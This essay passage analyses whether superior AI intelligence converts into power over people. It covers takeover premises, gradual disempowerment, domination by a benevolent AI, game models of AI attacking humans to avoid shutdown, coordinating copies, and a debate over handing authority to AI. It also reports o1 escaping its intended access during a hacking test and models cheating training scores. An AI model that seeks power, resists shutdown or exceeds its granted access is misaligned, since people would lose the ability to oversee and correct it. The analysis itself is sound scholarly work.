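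Lawmakers could start with a narrow duty not to exploit obvious mistakes, much as courts already refuse to enforce some extremely one-sided contracts. An agent could still bargain hard over a bicycle, but it could not charge a buyer more than the list price because the buyer's agent had revealed a large budget. A marketplace could enforce that rule automatically by comparing the final price with the advertised one.

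## Does greater intelligence give an AI power?

The agents in Anthropic's market could haggle but couldn't threaten anyone, because they had only a small budget and a channel for posting offers. If unequal intelligence causes harm only through coercion, a far more intelligent agent in the same position would be just as harmless. This is reassuring about advanced AI only if an AI can become much more intelligent than people and still stay in that position.

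People who think it wouldn't stay there usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The gap premise: AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. The motive premise: some of these systems will have reason to seek power over people.
3. The conversion premise: an agent that is much more intelligent than everyone else and seeks power will get it, even if it starts with none.
4. So some AI systems will be able to coerce people.

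A defender of the coercion-only view can accept the gap premise and still feel safe if either of the other two premises is false. Philosophers sometimes assume both. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power so as to examine what would happen to people next, but notes that many doubt this assumption.

### Authority and trust

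The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among those who doubt the conversion premise. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition has the same problem. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since, as Patel observes, physicists don't run the world.

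Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else. A president can send an army abroad because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and the generals wouldn't obey a smarter person who lacked that authority. Patel adds that developers are making AI smarter mainly by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think skill at those tasks has much to do with power. He accepts, though, that a digital mind could have a politician's drive and skills.

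The chief executives of large Swedish companies stood out more for their test scores than for their height, so Patel probably goes too far when he suggests that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with this kind of intelligence. But his main point doesn't depend on that comparison.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, replies that powerful people do use the greatest intelligence available, because "they hire all the physicists". This is true but only partly answers Patel. The physicists who built the atomic bomb made the US government more powerful, but the government decided whether to use it. If AI systems are like those physicists, their intelligence will increase the power of whoever employs them. The essay adds that computers could do the hiring themselves. But an AI would first need money and people willing to work for it.

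Trust may be easier for an AI to win than Patel allows. A commenter on Patel's essay imagines an election in which only one candidate can talk to every voter individually. The other candidate might still win, but only with a massive advantage elsewhere. An AI can't stand for election, but it could work for a candidate.

### Skill without power

Superhuman skill doesn't always give an AI power. An ordinary phone can run a chess program that would beat the world champion, yet decades of superhuman play have brought these programs no money, allies or influence. A chess program takes in a position and returns a move, and no move can restart the program if its opponent shuts it down.

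The example is limited because a chess program can't reason about anything except chess, including the laptop it runs on. A more general model is a better test. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. *ai is not normal technology* uses this result as evidence that AI can do original work. The model gained no money or position from the discovery. But it was working on geometry and wasn't trying to gain power, so this is weak evidence that an AI that tried would fail.

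### Limits outside the machine

However intelligent an AI is, people may still be able to decide how much power it gets. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They describe a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and its effects on society. They say that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to step in. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

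Suppose a bank releases money only when a named employee signs for it. An AI that isn't authorized to sign couldn't withdraw money just by becoming ten times better at planning. It would still have to persuade the employee or forge the signature.

Persuasion is therefore one of the most likely ways for an AI to turn intelligence into power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* counters with a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. The experiment shows that it's possible to be more persuasive than ordinary people. But it doesn't refute the prediction, because changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting a bank employee to risk prison.

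Narayanan and Kapoor also give figures on how slowly people adopt existing AI capabilities. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These figures are now old, and slow adoption may only delay when AI systems gain power.

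People may also give an AI more power than is safe. A company that has an employee check every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and an employee who has just approved 500 decisions may not read the next one.

Some routes to power don't require anyone's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same would apply to an AI that broke into a computer system on its own. They also admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

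### Money, allies and a legal name

According to Grace, intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. An AI might have none of these other advantages. In her example, Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David starts with more control over the world. Grace knows of no reason to accept the usual argument's assumption that Charlotte will end up with more control than David, whatever else he has.

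People could arrange for AIs to start with much less power than humans. An AI has no vote and can't own a house. When a company uses one to write advertisements, the fee goes to the company, so the AI has no wages to save. Employers also have reason to prefer a less able worker whose aims they understand over an AI, because they can't easily check an AI's aims.

Grace thinks people also overestimate how much a single clever mind can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it, but his help didn't make the work quick. Someone twice as clever as anybody else can earn enough to buy more of the technology everyone else can buy, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than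 a person to produce better weapons than a whole country can.

These points make it much less likely that a single AI could rapidly turn its intelligence into power, but it could still gain power through other people. An adviser who holds no office can still govern a country if the king signs whatever the adviser drafts. Grace describes this danger in one possible future, where people distrust AI systems and keep them out of positions of power, but the systems are very persuasive and there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand power to them.

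### Does the argument prove too much about corporations?

Grace tests the argument by putting corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare. They can do far more than any individual, and they gather money and influence. If the argument works for AI, corporations should have destroyed humanity or taken control of it by now. They cause real problems, but few people think they will end the human race.

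She anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, or aren't clever or single-minded enough. She answers that the argument about AI should then mention those differences, since its conclusion depends on them.

A corporate board that ordered a massacre would need employees to carry it out, and some of them would refuse or call the police. If AI agents did the work instead, this protection would be gone unless the agents were also inclined to refuse. Comparing AI to corporations will therefore become less reassuring as companies replace their staff with AI.

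The English East India Company, a corporation with its own army, ruled much of India until 1858. Companies today are no less clever, but governments don't let them keep armies of that kind. The contrast supports the coercion-only view, because the East India Company's soldiers made it so dangerous. The company's history also shows that an organisation set up to trade can acquire soldiers if nobody stops it.

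### A society of copies

Patel doesn't conclude that AI will remain weak. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Jones thinks this is because people in more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, so each person benefits from the intelligence of the others. Causation may partly run the other way, since rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores.

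Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died so poor that he was buried in an unmarked grave. His intelligence brought him very little power, but Britain had many people like him, and their inventions helped it build an empire. Patel expects something similar with AI, in which automated firms outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" without any single AI having to outwit the world.

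If so, the conversion premise could be true of a group of AI systems even if it is false of each one. The right human comparison also changes. The Nordic records describe clever individuals who live among other people, but a company of AI agents may be more like a country full of people like Trevithick.

Copying makes an AI easier to compare to a society. Another reader of Patel's essay argues that people need one another because they all have similar abilities, so anyone with a large project has to recruit help. Helpers want wages and may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI could instead start new copies of itself, which would share its knowledge and perhaps its aims. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals in ways that people might not detect. Patel argues that power comes from getting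 many others to collaborate with you, so if an AI can make its own collaborators, it needs less authority and trust to get started.

If 1,000 copies of an AI each thought ten times as fast as a person and worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, together they would do as much thinking as 1,000 × 10 × 4.2 = 42,000 people. Grace's example of von Neumann would no longer fit, because the copies would be closer to half the staff of the Manhattan Project than to one brilliant recruit. Grace says the outcome probably depends on the total amount of thinking that AI systems do. If together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million civilisations, they probably could. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows.

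Teams of agents already exist. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted the report as further evidence that teams of agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no supervision, but they found it less impressive than it sounded. The "single prompt" that started the work ran to thousands of lines, Google was unclear about how much people had helped, and the agents may have reproduced code from the internet.

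None of this shows that thousands of copies would pursue a common aim against people's wishes. Copies with different instructions might interfere with each other, and they might all make the same mistake. They would also need a lot of computing hardware, which someone owns and can switch off.

Who gains power depends on who that owner is and whether the owner stays in charge. If a company keeps control of its agents, the company gains the power, as Britain did from its inventors. The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects the owners to lose control. His essay *Control Inversion*, which Clark (2025) recommends in *Import AI 435*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them.

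### The man in the top tier

The gap premise is harder to judge than it looks, because people may be bad at recognising ability far above their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, makes this point in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr Humman, a chess player in a small American town, believes that anyone who understands the game's core ideas has reached the "top tier", where players have different strengths but nobody is better overall.

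An International Master called Mr Assi visits the town, and Humman puts his own chance of beating him at 40 per cent. A neighbour looks up the ratings and finds that International Masters are rated at least 2400, so Humman would need about 2330 to have that chance. His rating is far lower. Assi beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman thinks the game was close until he lost his last rook, and blames luck. He then suggests they team up so each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

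Humman can't see what Assi is doing differently. Assi looks many moves ahead, but only the present position seems real to Humman, so the decisive moment appears to come from nowhere. People may be making the same mistake when they notice that even the cleverest humans rarely get their way and infer that no mind could be much more effective.

The parable shows that this inference is unsafe, but it can't show how much room there is above human ability. Some tasks have none, since nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. A wider gap in chess also gives the stronger player no power over anyone's life. After losing, Humman goes shopping, and he keeps his job and his high opinion of himself. Yudkowsky's story supports the gap premise, or at least removes one reason for rejecting it, but it doesn't affect the conversion premise.

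### When would an agent want power?

On the motive premise, Tarsney asks whether we could predict that an agent would seek power without knowing anything about its ultimate goals. He imagines an agent that faces a series of choices, mixed with chance events, and always picks the option with the best expected result. At each point, some set of futures is still open to it, each with its own probabilities. Tarsney counts the agent as more powerful when this set is larger. To represent our ignorance of its goals, he assigns them at random, favouring no outcome in advance.

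If one position offers everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. For example, a train ticket valid to Leeds or York is at least as good as one valid only to Leeds, so someone who knew nothing about a traveller's plans should bet that the traveller will choose the more flexible ticket.

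Most real choices aren't like this, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power could then predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of control over them. It could rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Or it could give one outcome a half chance and leave the other three with a sixth each. Its choice depends on what it wants:

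| Kind of control | Expected result if the agent dreads one outcome (0) and is happy with the rest (1) | Expected result if the agent wants one outcome (1) and has no use for the rest (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Give one outcome a half chance | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the option that rules out the one outcome it dreads, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the option with a better chance of the one outcome it wants. Neither option gives more power in a sense that both agents would care about.

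The prediction becomes much firmer if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every lesser kind, so nearly any agent would want it if gaining it required no sacrifice. Tarsney shows that power close to absolute would be nearly as attractive.

Trying to gain power would usually carry some risk, though. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and expects 0.9 if it leaves things as they are. It rates near-absolute power at 0.99 and being shut down, which would follow a failed attempt, at 0. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 0.9 / 0.99, or about 91 per cent. If it expects only 0.2 from leaving things alone, it should try whenever its chance is above about 20 per cent. An agent that is already getting most of what it wants therefore has much less reason to take the risk.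 Grace makes the same point about her own life, saying that controlling the universe might help her find romance but is so difficult that the idea is laughable.

Greater intelligence could weaken this deterrent by raising the chance of success. A plan that would be absurd for Grace might be sensible for an agent that could expect to win. So the motive premise depends partly on the other two, because an agent would have more reason to try if the gap in intelligence were wider or if intelligence were easier to convert into power. Tarsney thinks his results may be of little use for predicting what agents would do in a world where many have similar abilities and none could hope for anything like absolute power.

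His results also depend on assumptions that real AI systems may not meet:

- The agent always maximises its expected result. Many systems may be less consistent than that.
- Its goals are random. Developers try to train systems to have particular goals, and Tarsney is unsure how hard that will turn out to be.
- It doesn't mind seeking power. A system could have an aversion to it, as many people do, although an agent with random preferences would be just as likely to enjoy it.

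Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to be power over anyone. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone having lost anything. One agent's power comes at the expense of another's only when they want different things and won't give way. So even if the motive premise is true of some AI systems, they would have reason to coerce people only where people stood in the way of something they wanted.

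### What people have let AI agents do

How people already use AI agents is some evidence of whether people will keep AI systems away from power. In early 2026 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent system now called OpenClaw, which lets a language model operate its user's software without supervision. RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026) reports that people of all backgrounds were soon using it to answer their emails and text messages, arrange meetings and manage files. Some also let it change settings and data, and write and run new code.

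These users did decide how much power to grant, as Narayanan and Kapoor say people can, but many of them granted a lot. An agent that sends emails from its owner's account also acts with the owner's authority. A colleague who receives an instruction from that account will probably follow it, even though the agent has no legal rights of its own. Large organisations want to use AI for more consequential tasks. *ai is not normal technology* reports that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons. In that case the Pentagon would hold the power, at least as long as it could supervise the model.

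An AI system has also gained access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a hacking exercise in which the program o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system for the test programs, and used it to restart the target in a way that revealed the answer. This counts against the idea that an AI will have only the access people choose to give it. It is much weaker evidence for the motive premise, because o1 was pursuing the task its testers had set, and there is no sign that it was seeking power over anybody.

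Some prominent researchers take all three premises seriously. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long worried about an AI takeover. One reason for concern is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, so models may learn to cheat the scoring. This mainly supports the motive premise, since it suggests that models may not end up with the goals developers try to give them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and take control. His warning concerns the gap and conversion premises.

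Both men know the technology very well, so their alarm deserves weight. But a takeover also depends on how governments, companies and ordinary users respond, and expertise in training models is less useful for predicting that. Narayanan and Kapoor also know the technology, and they expect people to keep control.

### When human experience would be a good guide

Among people, high intelligence gives only modest help in gaining power. For that to be a good guide to AI, four conditions would have to hold:

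- The gap would have to be about as large as the gaps between people. The Nordic records can't tell us about a mind that is as far above the best human as Assi is above Humman.
- The abler agents would have to be independent individuals. Brilliant people compete with each other, and a swindler's partner may go to the police. Copies of one AI might have no reason to do either.
- Each side would have to need the other. Clever people depend on farmers and nurses, and AI systems still depend on people to build their chips and supply their electricity. They may not always do so. After computers began to beat the best chess players, the former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer, but *ai is not normal technology* says that by about 2013 the person had nothing left to contribute.
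- Someone would have to be able to enforce the rules against the abler side, without the abler side escaping the enforcement or taking it over. Swedish judges are about as intelligent as the people they sentence. People supervising a far more intelligent AI would not be its equals, and they might have to rely on another AI to explain what it was doing.

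## Could an AI that never coerces anyone still do harm?

Unequal intelligence could do harm even without coercion. Suppose advanced AI systems always obey the law, never steal from people, lie to them or threaten them, and never try to control the courts or the police. These systems would still compete with people for work, and governments and companies might stop needing people. The systems might also be able to coerce everyone, even if they never did.

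### When trade doesn't pay the rent

Economists have a good reason to think people could keep earning money alongside machines that are better at everything. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a robot run by an AI can assemble 100 radios or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can assemble 1 radio or cook 2 meals. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 radios for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a radio. If the person and the robot's owner trade at 3 radios a meal, the person can cook for an hour and get 6 radios instead of assembling 1. The owner gets 2 meals for 6 radios, whereas having the robot cook them would mean assembling 10 fewer radios.

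Both sides would still gain from trading even if the robot became a thousand times better at both jobs. But the principle of comparative advantage shows only that the person does better by trading than by not trading, and what the person earns may still not be enough to live on.

Suppose a robot can make 100 radios or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a human can cook 2 meals. If a radio sells for $2, an hour of robot time is worth $200. The robot can cook 2 meals in 6 minutes, which is $20 of its time, so nobody will pay a human cook more than $20 an hour, ignoring the cost of ingredients. If factories then build so many robots that the price of a radio falls to 10 cents, an hour of robot time is worth only $10, and a cook can earn at most $1 an hour.

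| | Robots scarce | Robots plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Most a cook can earn in an 8-hour day | $160 | $8 |
| Three meals | $30 | $1.50 |
| A room for the night | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $90 | −$33.50 |

Food gets cheaper, but the room doesn't, because the robots' owners want land too and nobody can make more of it. The cook still gains from trade, since an hour's pay buys 10 radios and an hour at the workbench would produce only 1, but the pay doesn't cover the rent.

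*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for land, energy and raw materials. It also gives a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. If the model is right, workers could infer little about their later wages from good wages in the early years.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful. They argue that people may stay better than AI at some valuable tasks, and that even if they don't, AI labour may be too valuable to use for every task people can do. The second argument corresponds to the column in the example where robots are scarce. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI labour will stay scarce once companies can build more AI systems.

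It also matters who owns the robots. A cook who owned one could rent it out at $10 an hour, day and night, and collect $240 a day. People who have only their work to sell are in the most danger.

The cook is worse off than before because a more capable competitor became cheap and displaced them. A defender of the coercion-only view could point out that force also enters this story, since a bailiff evicts the cook when the rent goes unpaid, and the police will clear the cook's tent if it is pitched in an empty field. Property law does rely on coercion, but the bailiff and the police were also there when robots were scarce, and the cook had no trouble with them then.

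### When institutions stop needing people

The cook could vote for a government that taxes the robots' owners and shares out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this solution would last. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

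In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as workers. States need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight.

If AI can fill these roles, competition will push companies and states to let it. A firm that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear a neighbour with faster machines. Nobody has to plot against humanity for this to happen. Each replacement removes a reason for companies and states to look after people. It also weakens people's deliberate control over them, because people without wages can't boycott a company or go on strike.

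Some writers call this problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse governments. A ruler who lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive taxpayers, so schools and courts can decay without much harm to the ruler. AI could provide revenue in the same way, but it could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to keep loyal.

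Sharing the profits from AI would feed people without restoring their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it might even reduce that power, because citizens would come to depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

The argument is plausible, but it probably exaggerates how closely institutions follow their incentives. Norway found large amounts of oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them rather well because they vote. But most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives pensioners an advantage that everyone might lack in an automated economy.

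*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume people won get in the way of AI's advance. To some extent, they already do. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, so it's hard to know how well a serious attempt would work.

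Their worst outcomes do involve coercion, since a state that no longer needed its people could suppress them with little risk. But the coercion would come only after people had lost their jobs, their influence and the ability to punish the state for mistreating them. Unlike Hume's weak creatures, who were helpless from the start, these people would have become helpless gradually, without anyone threatening them.

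This is only partly a case for the gap view. An AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to replace them, since being nearly as good and much cheaper may be enough. Intelligence matters more directly to another kind of dependence. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then have no independent way to notice a bad decision.

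### A benevolent master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people would lose their freedom even if a superintelligent AI looked after them perfectly. In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023), he starts from the republican idea of freedom, which Philip Pettit has done much to revive. On this view, a person is unfree if they are dominated, meaning that someone else can interfere with them at will.

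Sparrow applies this to AI. A superintelligence could presumably override any human decision. If it were benevolent, it would leave people alone or interfere only for their own good. But people would still depend on its goodwill to make their own choices, so they would be dominated even if it never interfered.

According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Elon Musk has long expected a similar future, in which superintelligence makes humans "like pet Labradors". A well-loved Labrador has a comfortable life, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it is put down.

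One reply to Sparrow is that law could remove the arbitrary power. Republicans object to interference only when it is arbitrary. A tax inspector takes citizens' money but doesn't dominate them if he acts under laws they can challenge and change. A superintelligence that answered to the same laws might be more like the inspector than a slave owner.

But somebody has to hold it to those laws. An inspector who demands bribes can end up in prison. If nobody could stop the superintelligence, it would obey the law only as long as it wanted to, and people would again depend on its goodwill.

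Another reply is that the AI's goodwill might be completely reliable. A slave owner can wake up in a bad mood, or die and leave the estate to a cruel son, but neither risk has an equivalent in an AI whose character was permanently fixed. If it wouldn't want to interfere under any circumstances, it seems odd to say that it could interfere "at will".

This reply has more force for an AI than for a human master, because people might be able to choose the AI's character and check it before giving it any power. If they could also change its character later, they would have real control, and Sparrow's argument would no longer apply. If they couldn't, everyone born afterwards would live under a decision made by a few engineers and would not be free in Sparrow's sense, though they might be very safe.

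Sparrow's argument doesn't refute the coercion-only view, because the superintelligence he describes can coerce people. But it does mean that people may have lost something even if an AI behaves well.

Whether they would be worse off depends on how much this kind of freedom is worth. Some of its value is practical. An employee whose boss can dismiss her on a whim watches what she says even if the boss is kind, and people might be just as careful around an AI that could take away everything they had. Someone who felt no such pressure, and lived exactly as they would have otherwise, would be harmed only if freedom from domination is valuable in itself, as Sparrow thinks it is.

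### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will want. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. He argues that they would look for a place where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and the law kept thieves in check, rather than compare how each country's people answered a survey about values.

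Hanson compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. The retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. In a very rich economy, their savings should buy a comfortable life however strange the neighbours' tastes are. He concludes that a law both sides can accept matters most in the long run.

People in this position couldn't enforce the law themselves, so the robots would have to. Hanson hopes the robots would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. A robot that helped rob the retirees would then weaken the rules that protected its own property. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents would value a proposed social contract with AI as protection against each other as well as against humans.

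Robots have a good reason to respect property in general, but they might find a way to exclude humans. In Jefferson's time, Virginia's courts protected each planter's property, including enslaved people, from other planters. The law reliably protected those who made it and excluded everyone else for generations.

Hanson's retirees also have savings. Even if the legal system were excellent and robots never stole anything, the cook in the earlier example could still have nowhere to sleep.

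### Making peace pay

Salib, a lawyer, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how the law could give AI systems a reason to be peaceful. At present a company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it whenever it likes. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company has a reason to replace it with one whose goals match better. The AI then has a reason to resist, and because the state would support the company, the AI also has a reason to act against people in general.

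They model this as a game between humans and AI in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

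This is a prisoner's dilemma, like a single round of the Heidelberg game. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. The exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same.

Salib and Goldstein argue that promising never to shut the AI down wouldn't help much, because the AI would have no reason to believe the promise. A peace treaty has a similar problem, since nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. They propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size, and either side would lose all future bargains by attacking.

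Trade has to be worth a lot for this to work. Suppose trade gives each side an extra *T* for as long as there is peace, so each gets 3,000 + *T*. A side that attacks a peaceful partner still gets 5,000, so peace is the better choice only if *T* is more than 2,000. If *T* is 3,000, for example, each side gets 6,000 by keeping the peace.

Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game like this with two equilibria, one peaceful and one hostile. In an equilibrium, neither side would want to change its choice alone. Trade can make peace possible, but each side also has to believe that the other will choose peace.

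Salib and Goldstein mostly assume that judges, police and soldiers will enforce the law by default. They later relax this assumption and argue that law can still help humans and AI systems coordinate. But they limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, roughly at human level with wide margins on either side. A system that could reliably defeat humanity might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them.

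The value of trade also depends on what people have to sell. The cook gains from selling meals at a dollar an hour, but an AI would give up little to keep buying them. Treating humanity as one player hides how people would share the gains. If the owners of computing hardware collected nearly all of them, humanity in the model could benefit greatly from peace while the cook's position didn't improve.

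Giving AI systems rights could also weaken people's position. *Against Coercion* proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the hardware it needs to exist, with nobody able to take them away. The AI might then have less reason to fight, but its former owners could no longer lawfully switch it off. Salib and Goldstein, who propose more limited rights, acknowledge that those rights carry risks and would not prevent every conflict.

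### Peace without a police force

Powerful agents sometimes coexist peacefully without any law. Ethiopian wolves wander among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, although these would be easy prey. One explanation is that the wolves catch rodents more easily among the monkeys and keep other predators away. Rival companies often look for new customers instead of trying to destroy each other, because a fight would cost them more than they could win.

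Some people expect AI systems and humans to reach a similar accommodation. They accept that a more capable AI could more easily conquer humanity, but say it could also more easily cooperate with people or stay out of their way. If so, greater ability gives an AI no more reason to choose conquest than peace.

An AI that prefers avoiding humans to conquering them may reverse that preference as it becomes more capable, because reducing the losses from both plans helps the one with larger losses most. Suppose the AI would gain 50 and lose 10 by avoiding humans, but gain 120 and lose 100 by conquering them. Avoiding them is better, with a net gain of 40 rather than 20. If greater ability cuts both losses by nine-tenths, the net gain is 49 from avoiding them and 110 from conquering them.

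Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise a similar concern in *Misalignment or misuse?* when they discuss whether seeking extreme power would be worthwhile for an AI. They think the benefits of disempowering humanity could be very high, and that a sufficiently superior AI might find it easy. The benefits would be greatest for an AI with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, since more resources would always help, while an AI that only wanted to have fun tonight would soon have enough. They consider the argument credible but not yet established.

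In this kind of accommodation, each side enforces the peace itself, by being able to hurt the other or withhold something useful. It may work well while humans and AI systems are roughly matched. If humans fell far behind, they would have to hope that the AI found them useful or took no interest in them. Even indifference might not protect them, since farmers who were indifferent to orangutans still harmed them by taking their forest.

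### Giving power away

People might also hand power to AI systems willingly. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever do so.

On 25 November the news site Axios published a report by Mills on Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills connected this view with past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February, for example, that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Mills also noted that Amodei had said people should in many cases stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine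 human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accepted that AI might need limits on building its own successors, and that companies might have to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses. According to Castro, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

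Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the post consistent with Amodei's past public statements. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he called the report's framing uncharitable at best, since people already let AI make some decisions whenever they use it to write software.

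The two accounts conflict less than they seem to from the headlines, because Axios reported what some employees believed and Amodei's post described his own views. The executives' public positions are close too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Mills quoted in defence of human agency, has also called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea".

People in the AI industry may expect humans to hand control to AI without wanting that to happen. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI company who said that rule by AI wasn't their preferred outcome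 but was much better than everyone dying. Someone who agrees to a handover because they think the alternative is everyone dying has consented only in a weak sense, even if no AI has threatened them.

The best argument for handing some decisions to AI is that it could save lives. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, it's hard to justify refusing to use them, and a passenger gives up little power as long as the car stops when asked. But a government that let an AI command its army might be unable to reverse the decision, because the army would no longer be under human command. The AI could then coerce everyone, even though it had gained that power without threatening anybody.

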